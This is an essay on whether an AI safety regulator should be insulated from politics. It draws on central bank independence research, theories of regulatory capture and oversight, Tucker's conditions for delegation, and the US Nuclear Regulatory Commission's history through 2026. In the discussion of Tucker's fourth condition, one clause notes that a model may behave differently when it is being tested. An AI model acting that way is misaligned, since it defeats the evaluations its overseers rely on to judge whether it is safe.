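The equivalent of Rogoff's banker would be an official who puts more weight on safety than voters do. This official would hold firm against a popular but dangerous release, but would probably respond too little to unexpected benefits. During an epidemic, for example, the official might spend too long blocking a model that had narrowly failed its test but could speed up work on a vaccine. AI changes quickly and often surprises its developers, so this weakness could do serious harm. *The crisis of long-termism* makes a related argument about the European Union, questioning the old claim that independent institutions are better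 at pursuing long-term goals, given how often they now have to govern through emergencies.

The analogy with central banks fails most seriously on measurement. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, so the public soon finds out if a central bank breaks its promise on inflation. "Acceptable catastrophic risk" has no agreed measure, so a safety body could lower its standards for years without anyone noticing, as long as no catastrophe happened.

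This also rules out most of the alternatives to insulation. Nobody can tie an official's pay to a risk that can't be measured. Reputation doesn't help much either. In their other paper of that year, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon showed that repeated dealings with the public can partly replace formal rules, but the public needs a record of results to judge. For AI, the nearest substitute is probably a set of published tests with pass marks fixed in advance. Outsiders could then check whether the body applied its own rules, but not whether those rules were strict enough.

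Another difference is that Barro and Gordon assume everyone agrees on the government's goals, whereas people disagree about how much AI risk to accept. Insulation might therefore lock in one side's view. Debelle and Fischer distinguish between goal independence, the freedom to choose goals, and instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to achieve them. When they wrote in the 1990s, New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set its inflation goal. They conclude that none of the theories they reviewed supports letting a central bank choose its own goals. Likewise, the commitment argument supports protecting the officials who apply an AI risk limit, but not letting them choose the limit.

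### Does independence lower inflation?

Central banks are a good test of the argument because many countries have one and some are much more independent than others. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared sixteen industrialised countries. Inflation was lower and less variable where central banks were more independent of politicians, and independence seemed to have little effect on growth or unemployment.

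Rogoff's model suggests that central bank independence should have a drawback, and Debelle and Fischer found that countries with more independent central banks lost more output in recessions. In the early 1980s Germany, which had one of the most independent central banks, lost about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation, while the United States lost about 1.8%. This is also a problem for the commitment argument, because if people believed the German central bank's promises, wages should have adjusted quickly and the recession should have been milder.

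Debelle and Fischer also tested which features of central bank independence were linked to low inflation in seventeen countries. The strongest links were with a legal duty to keep prices stable and with control over the bank's tools, such as interest rates. Legal rules about appointments and relations with the government had no significant link. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a clear mandate and real powers may matter more to a safety body than long terms for its members.

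The most important criticism came from *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen, 1995), which argued that low inflation and independent central banks had a common cause. Banks and other financial firms dislike inflation, and where they have political influence they get both low inflation and an independent central bank. Posen estimated this influence from four features of each country: whether banks could also deal in securities or insurance, whether the central bank left bank supervision to another body, whether the country was a federation, and how divided its legislature was among parties. In seventeen countries between 1950 and 1989, an increase of one standard deviation in this index went with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. Once the index was included, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. The index is crude, since federations may have low inflation for other reasons,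 but the result shows that the early correlations had proved little.

Posen quotes an objection by the economist Bennett McCallum that applies to any kind of delegation. If a government can't commit itself to low inflation, why should anyone believe its commitment to leave the central bank alone? One reply is that interference is easier to see, because a minister can quietly relax a policy but dismissing a central banker makes the news. Visibility only helps if someone powerful objects, and Posen thinks the financial sector did so for central banks.

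An AI safety body might not have a supporter like that. It could block the products of the companies with the most money and expertise in AI. Insurers might support it because they could have to pay for a disaster. Voters who worry about AI might support it too, but they would have to organise and stay organised between crises.

More recent research supports a smaller effect. *Central bank independence* (Nagel, 2026), a speech by the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, reviews this research. Nagel has an obvious interest in the answer, but his review includes unfavourable findings. Most studies that try to separate cause from effect still find that independence lowers inflation, though often by less than simple correlations suggest. One found that in advanced economies, inflation fell after reforms gave central banks more independence. But another, covering more than 100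 countries, found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Two studies comparing rich and developing countries reached opposite conclusions about which group benefits.

Part of the explanation is that laws are a poor guide to practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti note that a central bank's actual independence also depends on informal arrangements, the quality of its research department and the personalities involved. Nagel recounts that in developing countries they found no link between legal independence and inflation, but found higher inflation where central bank governors changed more often. But governors may lose their jobs because inflation is high, so this isn't clear evidence that independence lowers inflation. Nagel also cites research by Vasso Ioannidou and colleagues, who found that legal independence has grown since 1980 while appointments of governors have become more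 political, which weakens the benefit of that independence.

The simple model doesn't predict how markets reacted to recent pressure on the Federal Reserve, which keeps a legal protection that most US agencies have lost. Two Bundesbank economists found that after President Trump's posts and reported remarks about the Fed, share prices and the dollar fell and gold rose, but expected inflation didn't rise. They think investors were worried about American institutions more generally. If so, attacking an independent body can do harm for reasons that have little to do with the policy it runs.

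### Tying the next government's hands

Governments have also given independence to regulators of electricity, telecoms and other industries. Majone (1998) applies the commitment argument to these regulators in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*. A company deciding whether to lay cable that will take twenty years to pay for itself needs to know that the rules will outlast the current government. Ministers can't promise this, because the next government can change the rules, but an agency outside their direct control can make the promise more believable.

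Politicians may also insulate an agency to restrain their opponents when they expect to lose an election. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005), a study of seventeen countries and seven sectors, treats this as a separate explanation from credibility, where a government delegates to restrain itself. Gilardi adds that governments have less need to delegate for either reason in countries with many veto players, meaning people or parties who can each block a change in policy, because policies there are already hard to reverse.

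The political scientist Terry Moe developed the less flattering explanation for the United States. A group that wins power knows that its opponents will win it later, so it builds agencies that are hard for anyone to control, even though it gives up some control itself. The opponents usually take part in the negotiations too. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, Moe argues that the opponents look for chances to impose structures that make the agency work badly and open it to outside control. The resulting design is a compromise between the two sides and may suit neither the public nor the agency's task.

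A coalition worried about AI might therefore create a safety body whose members had long terms and protected funding just before an election the coalition expected to lose. Its opponents might agree only if the body had to hold lengthy hearings before blocking a model, or had too few staff to test one. Later politicians would then struggle both to control the body and to use it to regulate AI. A coalition that favours fast development could also insulate a body with a weak mandate, making it harder for a later majority to introduce strict rules.

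Handing decisions to an independent body can help the party in power even before it loses office. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) build a model in which voters choose between a government they know and an untested challenger. A central bank that is very strict on inflation leaves unemployment more uncertain, which makes the challenger seem riskier. Governments that want re-election therefore choose stricter central bankers than would be best for society. So politicians' willingness to give up a power is weak evidence that doing so benefits everyone else.

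Still, an arrangement made for selfish reasons may serve voters. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that a moderate amount of insulation can keep policy closer to what the majority wants, because elected politicians usually differ from the majority in one direction or the other. Suppose most voters want a safety standard of 10 on a scale of strictness, while one party would set it at 6 and the other at 14. Whichever party governs, policy is 4 points away from what voters want. If a safety body prefers 11 and the final standard is halfway between its view and the government's, the standard alternates between 8.5 and 12.5, an average of 2 points away. But the benefit disappears if the body's view is extreme. A body with full control that wanted a standard of 16 would be 6 points away, further than either party.

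### Expertise without independence

People who support a safety body often argue both that AI safety needs specialists and that the specialists need protection from politicians. The commitment argument is only about protection. Better technical advice wouldn't solve the problem it describes because, as Kydland and Prescott stress, a government can know exactly how its policies affect the economy and still do worse than it would if it could bind itself.

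The need for expertise doesn't show that the experts should decide. A minister can employ engineers, read their test results and make the decision. From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators technical analysis but could not regulate anyone. A politician who wants advice needs someone who shares their goals and knows more about how to reach them, while one who wants to make a credible promise needs an official who is willing to refuse when the politician wants to break it.

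Both arguments apply when a politician presses experts to change their findings. A minister who wants a model released might push its evaluators to call the safeguards adequate. The evaluators would need some independence to resist, but only secure jobs and the right to publish their results. The minister could still decide on the release, but would have to explain in public why a model that had failed its test was being released. This would take much less power from elected politicians than a fully independent body would. It would also be a weaker commitment, because a developer that expected the minister to give way would still have a reason to spend too little on safeguards.

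## What does insulation cost in accountability?

If a minister allows the release of a model that failed its safety test, voters can remove the government at the next election, but they can't remove a commissioner with a fixed term who makes the same decision. Critics call this a loss of accountability, though people use that word for almost anything they like in a government, including openness, fairness and efficiency.

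Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone isn't enough, so a developer that publishes its safety framework is accountable for it only if someone can question the company and impose consequences for a bad answer. Consultation isn't enough either, because it happens before a decision and accountability comes afterwards.

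Most devices of insulation weaken the consequences.

| Device | What it weakens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection, fixed terms | Politicians can't dismiss an official over an unpopular decision | Dismissal for neglect or misconduct |
| Staggered terms, party balance rules | An election can't replace the whole board at once | Gradual change through new appointments |
| Own funding | Legislators can't threaten the budget, and they lose the yearly budget hearing as an occasion for questions | Other hearings |
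| Own rulemaking power | No minister signs the rules, so no minister has to defend them | The body has to defend them itself |

None of these devices excuses officials from explaining themselves. A law can protect commissioners from dismissal and still make them publish their votes, give written reasons and testify when legislators ask. In that respect they may be more accountable than a legislator, who can vote against a safety bill without giving any reason.

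A small commission also reduces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. A legislature with hundreds of members has this problem, and so does New York's AI law, which divides the work among developers, the attorney general and a new state office.

### Voters can't remove the officials

Elections let people punish a government without turning against the whole political system. Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns in *Unelected Power* that this doesn't work for officials whom nobody can vote out. He thinks unprincipled delegation to such officials slowly erodes trust in government. If an insulated body approved a model that then helped someone kill thousands of people, voters might well conclude that the political system had failed them.

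Legislators are only weakly accountable for any single issue, because voters judge them on taxes, health care, immigration and everything else at once. Suppose a legislator won the last election by 55% to 45% and then voted for an AI release rule that 70% of voters think is too lax. If the legislator's supporters dislike the rule at the same rate, these disappointed supporters make up 38.5% of all voters. The legislator still wins unless more than 5% of all voters, or about 13% of the disappointed supporters, switch to the opponent because of AI. They would switch only if the opponent wanted a stricter rule.

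Voters who do care about an issue can also push politicians toward bad decisions. Stephenson and Gersen, in *Over-Accountability*, describe cases in which rational but poorly informed citizens reward them, so making politicians more accountable makes their decisions worse. AI could easily produce such cases, because voters notice a useful product more than a prevented disaster.

Still, even a weak threat of losing an election makes legislators somewhat accountable. They don't know which of their votes an opponent will attack, and after a disaster AI might be the issue that decides the election.

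A legislature could regain some power over an insulated body by controlling its annual budget. This is effective, but it removes much of the insulation. Tucker doesn't count the Securities and Exchange Commission as fully independent, because Congress approves its budget every year. A budget lasting several years would be a compromise.

The other remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, points out that a US agency may escape an override by pleasing only one of the House, the Senate and the president. With a sunset clause, the agency normally needs all three to agree to renew it. Legislators then have to assess regularly whether the body is doing its job well, but developers that want to get rid of it need only persuade one chamber to do nothing. Applying the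 sunset clause to the body's safety thresholds would be less risky than applying it to the body itself.

### Who makes the value choices?

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on air pollution that protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) points out that officials who apply the act have to weigh health against economic costs. They make this value judgement with far less public scrutiny than Congress gets. A rule that demanded "adequate safeguards" for AI would leave a similar judgement to a safety body.

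The public might not notice that the commission had made a value judgement. Suppose again that the law limits a model's chance of contributing to mass deaths to one in 10,000, and evaluators put a new model's chance somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The model passes on the low estimate and fails on the high one. The choice of estimate therefore decides the case, and it depends on how cautious the commissioners think society should be. But if the commission announces that it "used the upper bound", the choice sounds like a statistical convention.

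Written reasons can make such choices public, especially if the law requires the body to list every assumption that would have changed the result. Courts can then review those reasons. In the US, they are supposed to take a "hard look" at agency rules and reject arbitrary ones. Stephenson calls this a blunt form of control, since a court can reject a rule but generally can't propose a better one. Judges also have no more democratic authority than commissioners to decide how cautious society should be. A legislature could settle the matter by specifying in the statute which estimate the body must use.

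Legislators may prefer to leave decisions about AI safety to a commission. According to critics whom McCubbins summarises, Congress tends to create agencies when the public demands action and members can't agree on what to do. A legislator can vote for "adequate safeguards", take credit for protecting the public, and later blame the commission for blocking a popular model or approving a dangerous one.

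Tucker's remedy is to make the legislature set a clear objective after a public debate, so that people can tell whether the officials achieved it. He also wants the statute to state openly any power to override the officials' decisions. A legislator who complained about a blocked model would then have to explain why nobody had tried to reverse the decision.

### Would an AI agency become a "shadow legislator"?

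The more a safety body regulates, the more value choices it makes. A 2023 article published by the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that takes no policy positions itself, argued that an AI agency would regulate far too much. Legislatures create agencies for their specialised expertise, but companies use AI in every industry, and understanding how a model works isn't enough to regulate its use in policing, medicine or music. Existing agencies already have much of the knowledge needed to do that. The article concluded that an agency responsible for every use of AI would be "a shadow legislator that would replace Congress" and parts of dozens of other agencies.

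The best reply is to give the body a much smaller mandate. It could oversee only frontier developers, of which there are few, and only for catastrophic risks, leaving medical devices to the medical regulator and hiring software to the employment regulator. Its main questions, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, would draw on the technical knowledge that the article accepts is common to all AI. These questions also don't fit neatly into the work of any existing industry regulator.

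I think this reply is mostly right about scope, but a narrow mandate can still carry a lot of power. If the body blocks a general-purpose model, hospitals, schools and factories can't use it either. The mandate may also widen, because once smaller companies can build models as capable as today's frontier models, the body will want authority over them too. The legislature can limit this by itself defining which companies and risks the body covers, and by requiring a new vote to add more.

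### The benefits that a narrow mandate ignores

Officials whose only job is safety have good reason to be too cautious, because they care about their reputation for doing that job. If they approve a model that causes a disaster, there will be an inquiry and the public will know their names, but if they block a model that would have led to a new treatment, the patients it would have helped will probably never find out.

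Legislators could also tell the body to promote innovation, but then they would need to say which goal matters more. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital, but these goals are not ranked. Tucker argues that this left room for a chair appointed by President Trump to plan a shift in emphasis towards raising capital. An AI commission with two unranked goals could justify almost any decision by appealing to whichever goal suited it.

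Tucker would rank the goals, so that officials pursue the second only after they have met the first. For AI, the body could first make sure a model's risk was below the legal limit and then choose the least restrictive way of keeping it there. For example, it might let hospitals use a model that was too dangerous for general release. The law could also require every refusal to include an estimate of the benefits lost through delay. Such estimates would be rough, but outsiders could criticise them.

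### Would anyone notice capture?

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because each company gains enough from a favourable rule to organise for it, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. One of his examples was the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the 1930s. These tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where railways made short hauls, on which trucks could compete with them.

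Stigler's theory is about politicians as much as regulators. State governments set those truck limits, and companies can offer legislators votes and campaign money. So a country doesn't avoid capture by leaving AI to its legislature.

McCubbins mentions two weaknesses of a specialised body. Regulators depend on the industry for cooperation and information, and a company with enough money can exhaust an agency's budget in court. The Federalist Society article adds that companies which help to write the first rules can use them to raise their rivals' costs. In AI, capture could therefore make a safety body either too lenient or too strict. A leading developer might want an easy test for its own models, or an expensive test that a new competitor couldn't afford, so an outsider can't diagnose capture from the strictness of the rules alone.

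The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss questioned how common capture is in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection of studies they edited. They argued that scholars often infer capture just because a policy benefits an industry. To show capture properly, a scholar has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused the move. They thought capture was usually a matter of degree and that good institutional design could limit it.

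One study in the collection, by Christopher Carrigan, re-examined the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people called it a captured agency. Carrigan found that its emphasis on production and revenue largely reflected what elected politicians wanted. More political control would not obviously have made drilling safer.

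The collection is good evidence that capture isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that anyone would detect capture in a body that tests secret models. The test results may contain trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. Bank supervision has the same problem. Supervisors say they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values.

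### Police patrols and fire alarms

How closely a legislature has to watch a safety body depends on who else is watching it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine what an agency does to look for problems, while in "fire alarm" oversight they wait for citizens, companies or journalists to complain.

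Legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms, which save time, show which problems voters care about, and let legislators take credit for fixing something. McCubbins argues that fire alarms may also work better, and that legislators don't need to understand the technical details, only whether the agency is serving their interests.

This is much less reassuring for AI. A developer whose model the body has blocked will complain at once, with lawyers and an estimate of the lost profits. If the body wrongly approves a dangerous model, the people at risk don't know they have anything to complain about. Legislators who rely on fire alarms would therefore learn a lot about excessive caution and very little about excessive leniency until a disaster happened.

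Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, can work very badly when the activity is secret, as it is in intelligence agencies. Grossman and Simon (2008) interviewed Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, for *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*. He called intelligence "a black box" with no journalists, interest groups or academics watching it closely. Committee members also get little credit for preventing an attack that the public never hears about. Even in closed hearings, Graham said, the committee tended to concentrate on past scandals instead of future problems.

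Congress also divided oversight of the intelligence agencies badly. Some committees knew the agencies' secrets, while others controlled the budgets, usually without knowing those secrets. A legislature could avoid this mistake by giving one committee both access to confidential AI test results and control of the safety body's budget.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, explain when uninformed legislators can still oversee an agency. Legislators can investigate, ask the agency or ask an informed outsider, but investigating takes time, and both the agency and the outsider may lie. If legislators can't tell good decisions from bad ones, they don't know whether to reward or punish the agency, and delegation becomes abdication.

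Legislators can avoid being misled without an honest witness, but they need to know what the witness gains by lying. Penalties for lying help by making false claims less attractive. For AI, the law could punish false statements to legislators, protect employees who report problems, and give independent testers access to models. Legislators would learn much more from a warning by a tester with nothing to gain than from a complaint by a developer or its rival.

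Scholars disagree about how well Congress oversees the executive. Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office* argues that polarisation has largely ended routine "police patrol" oversight. But Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concluded that oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do, even though Congress isn't well designed for it. Selin's and Feinstein's findings are encouraging about ordinary agencies, but they don't show that Congress could oversee confidential tests of AI models.

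### Procedures as a form of control

Legislators can also reduce the need for oversight by controlling how an agency decides. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) note that elected politicians have limited resources for monitoring agencies. The paper treats procedures as another way to get agencies to do what the politicians intended.

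The main American example is notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency has to announce that it is considering a rule, invite comments and connect its decision to the evidence. Officials therefore can't surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has organised supporters. Legislators can see from the comments which groups object and how strongly, and the delay gives them time to intervene. The public record also makes a deal with an industry harder to hide, so the procedure is one of the better remedies for capture.

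Politicians can design procedures to favour a particular group, which political scientists call stacking the deck. McCubbins's example is the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. The original law made the commission contract with outside groups to write its rules, but the commission couldn't afford the full cost, so only groups willing to pay could take part.

However, the effect isn't always what politicians intended. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of how Medicare, the US health programme for older people, paid doctors. During notice and comment, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those Congress had meant to help. A safety body might likewise receive its longest and best comments from the companies it was supposed to restrain.

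Procedures also slow an agency down. According to *Political Origins of APA*, the 1946 act led to a body of law that favours the status quo. In AI, each extra hearing helps developers if they may release a model until the safety body forbids it, but keeps the model off the market if they need permission first. Notice and comment suits general rules, such as which tests every model must take, better than urgent decisions about one model.

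Procedures restrain politicians as well. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) describes them as an agreement between legislators and the president that makes it harder for any of them to push the agency away from the original bargain later. Strict procedures would therefore give a safety body some protection from political pressure even if politicians could dismiss its members at will.

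### Does AI safety meet Tucker's conditions?

Tucker gives the most detailed account of when a democracy should insulate officials. He thinks the best reason is the need for credible commitment, and that expertise alone isn't enough. But he notes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that commitment problems occur in every part of government, so this reason alone would justify handing almost everything to insulated officials.

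He therefore sets seven conditions, all of which a policy must meet after a wide public debate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them and applies them to US financial regulators. AI safety does unevenly:

1. Legislators can specify the goal. This is partly true. New York's law says how many deaths or how much damage makes a catastrophe, but not what probability of one is acceptable. Money and Banking finds a similar gap in the law on financial stability, where Tucker suggests a limit on how often a crisis should be expected. Legislators could write such a limit for AI, but nobody could yet measure reliably whether a model met it.

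2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. AI meets this condition if the mandate covers only mass-casualty risks, since hardly anyone wants more of those. Opinions about how much progress to give up for safety are less settled. Tucker thinks environmental policy fails for this kind of reason.

3. There is a problem of credible commitment. AI meets this condition, because a government may be tempted to relax a safety rule once a valuable model has failed its test.

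4. The policy tools are likely to work, and there are experts outside the body who can judge it. AI doesn't meet the first half. Safety tests can miss dangerous abilities, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Outside experts exist, but many of the best informed work for developers.

5. The body won't make big choices about values or about who gains and loses, or shift political power. This depends on the legislature. A body that applies a risk limit set by law could meet the condition, but one that chooses the limit would not. Even the first kind of body could cost one company billions of dollars and help its rivals.

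6. The legislature can oversee both the body and the law behind it. This varies by country. Tucker credits the UK's select committees with partly solving the problem there. The US Congress has the necessary powers, but its record with secret agencies is poor.

7. Society can give officials enough prestige to keep them loyal to the goal. This is uncertain. A central banker can become famous for low inflation, but few people will praise a safety official for a disaster that didn't happen, and a developer can offer the official a much better salary.

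AI safety clearly meets only the condition about commitment. A careful legislature could satisfy the conditions about preferences and value choices by writing a narrow mandate and setting the risk limit itself. The lack of reliable tests is harder to fix, because a legislature can't create them by statute.

On a strict reading, Tucker's conditions therefore count against a fully insulated AI safety body for now. He would instead have an expert body publish its findings and an elected politician make the decisions. Yet Money and Banking supports the Federal Reserve's independence in financial stability, even though the Fed's tools there are still developing and its goal is not numerical. A supporter of an AI safety body could argue that it deserves the same leniency because governments will have to make decisions about AI models before the tests are reliable. But unreliable tests are also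 a reason to keep those decisions easy to reverse, and insulation makes them harder to reverse.

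## How have insulated safety regulators performed in other industries?

The United States leaves the safety of reactors, aircraft and medicines largely to three specialised agencies. Congress wrote a short safety principle for each and left the agency to turn it into tests.

| Regulator | Principle in the statute | Insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | "Adequate protection" of public health and safety | Five members with staggered five-year terms and for-cause protection |
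| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | "Minimum standards" needed for safety | One administrator with a five-year term, under the transportation secretary |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A drug must be safe, with "substantial evidence" that it works | One commissioner with no fixed term, under the health secretary |

Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had most of the insulation from politics that supporters of an AI safety body usually want. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are also specialised, but their heads answer to politicians.

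### Nuclear power: one agency, two jobs

A 1954 law gave the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), three jobs: making weapons, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards (NRC, short history of nuclear regulation). During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation and reactor design were too weak. By 1974, even supporters of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should handle promotion and regulation (NRC, *Our History*). President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on October 11, 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

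The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. The old commission already had five commissioners, so the important change was to the mandate. Japan left promotion and regulation under one ministry for much longer. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, an inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the regulators and the plant's owner, and in 2012 Japan created a separate regulator.

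Congress never defined "adequate protection" numerically. The NRC's commissioners chose figures for a related safety goal in a 1986 policy statement. Under that goal, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face. The NRC estimated the existing risk at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. Unelected officials therefore made the kind of value judgement that Scherer would leave to legislators.

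The NRC's first serious failure came four years after it opened. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of a reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had clearly warned other plants.

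President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, the worst in the history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It harshly criticized the NRC's attitudes and management, and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, which would have made the agency less insulated. Carter kept the commissioners but gave the chair more power. The NRC began to focus much more on operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures that could grow into large ones.

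No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, and there are no confirmed deaths among the public from radiation released by one. But Davis-Besse came close to a serious accident in 2002, when workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the owner wait until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. Protecting commissioners from being fired without cause doesn't help against this kind of pressure, because it didn't come from politicians.

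### Did the NRC block new reactors?

President Trump made the opposite complaint, that the NRC has been far too strict, in his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025). According to the order, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed officials for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" and for charging applicants by the hour, which rewards slow reviews. He also pointed out that other ways of making electricity carry their own risks, such as air pollution.

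The last point is a good one, and a regulator with a narrow mandate could easily miss it. But the figures don't show that the NRC caused the decline. The Congressional Research Service notes that utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973. Some of those orders were placed before the NRC existed. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. However, the regulator probably had some part in the many cancellations that came after Three Mile Island, when new rules forced companies to redesign half-built plants.

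*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, contributed more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is there purely for safety, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase.

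The NRC's more recent licences are better evidence. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed fourteen large reactors. Companies finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. They abandoned two more in South Carolina partway through construction and never built the other ten. The owners of those twelve reactors gave them up despite having licences, mostly because construction was expensive, gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat.

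This doesn't fully clear the NRC. The fourteen reactors used fairly conventional designs, and companies with new designs might never have applied because they expected a long and costly review. Nobody can count the applications that were never made. The NRC probably made nuclear power slower and more expensive, but most of the reactors that were never built probably wouldn't have been built anyway.

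Elected politicians can be too cautious about reactors as well. After Fukushima, the German parliament voted to close every reactor in the country. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, 2022) estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from air pollution deaths, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power.

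### Pressure on the NRC since 2024

Congress was the first to change the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mandate. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2 in 2024, directed the commission to work efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Congress corrected what it saw as excessive caution by an open vote, without taking over any individual licensing decision.

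Trump's order went much further. It required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, rewrite its regulations wholesale and reconsider its model of radiation risk, which assumes that even the smallest dose does some harm. Under the order, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power", which brings the commission closer to the double role that Congress ended in 1974.

Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause (Los Angeles Times, *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025). A White House spokesperson said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Senators Murray, Whitehouse and Heinrich replied that the law allowed dismissal only for cause (*Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich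 Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson*).

Some of the strongest supporters of new reactors also objected. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, warned that arbitrary dismissals created uncertainty that could delay new reactors, as the commitment argument predicts.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Earlier that month the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, had defended its independence but argued that regulators had to license reactors faster because demand for power was rising (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does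 not mean isolation’*).

The NRC is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund it (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the risk model behind that requirement. The commissioners may have good scientific reasons for the new proposal, but its timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell scientific judgement from obedience. Murray and Kaptur asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had removed.

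The NRC also lost about 500 more staff than it hired between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC three new powers to hire, pay and reward staff, but by July 2026 it had used only one, to pay bonuses to 18 people. In a separate review that summer, GAO (2026) found that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier.

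Politicians have also narrowed the role of the NRC's second reviewer, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Congress created this panel of independent experts to advise the commission on reactor hazards. Trump's order told the NRC to cut the panel's staff to the legal minimum and limit its reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC announced a rule to that effect in November 2026.

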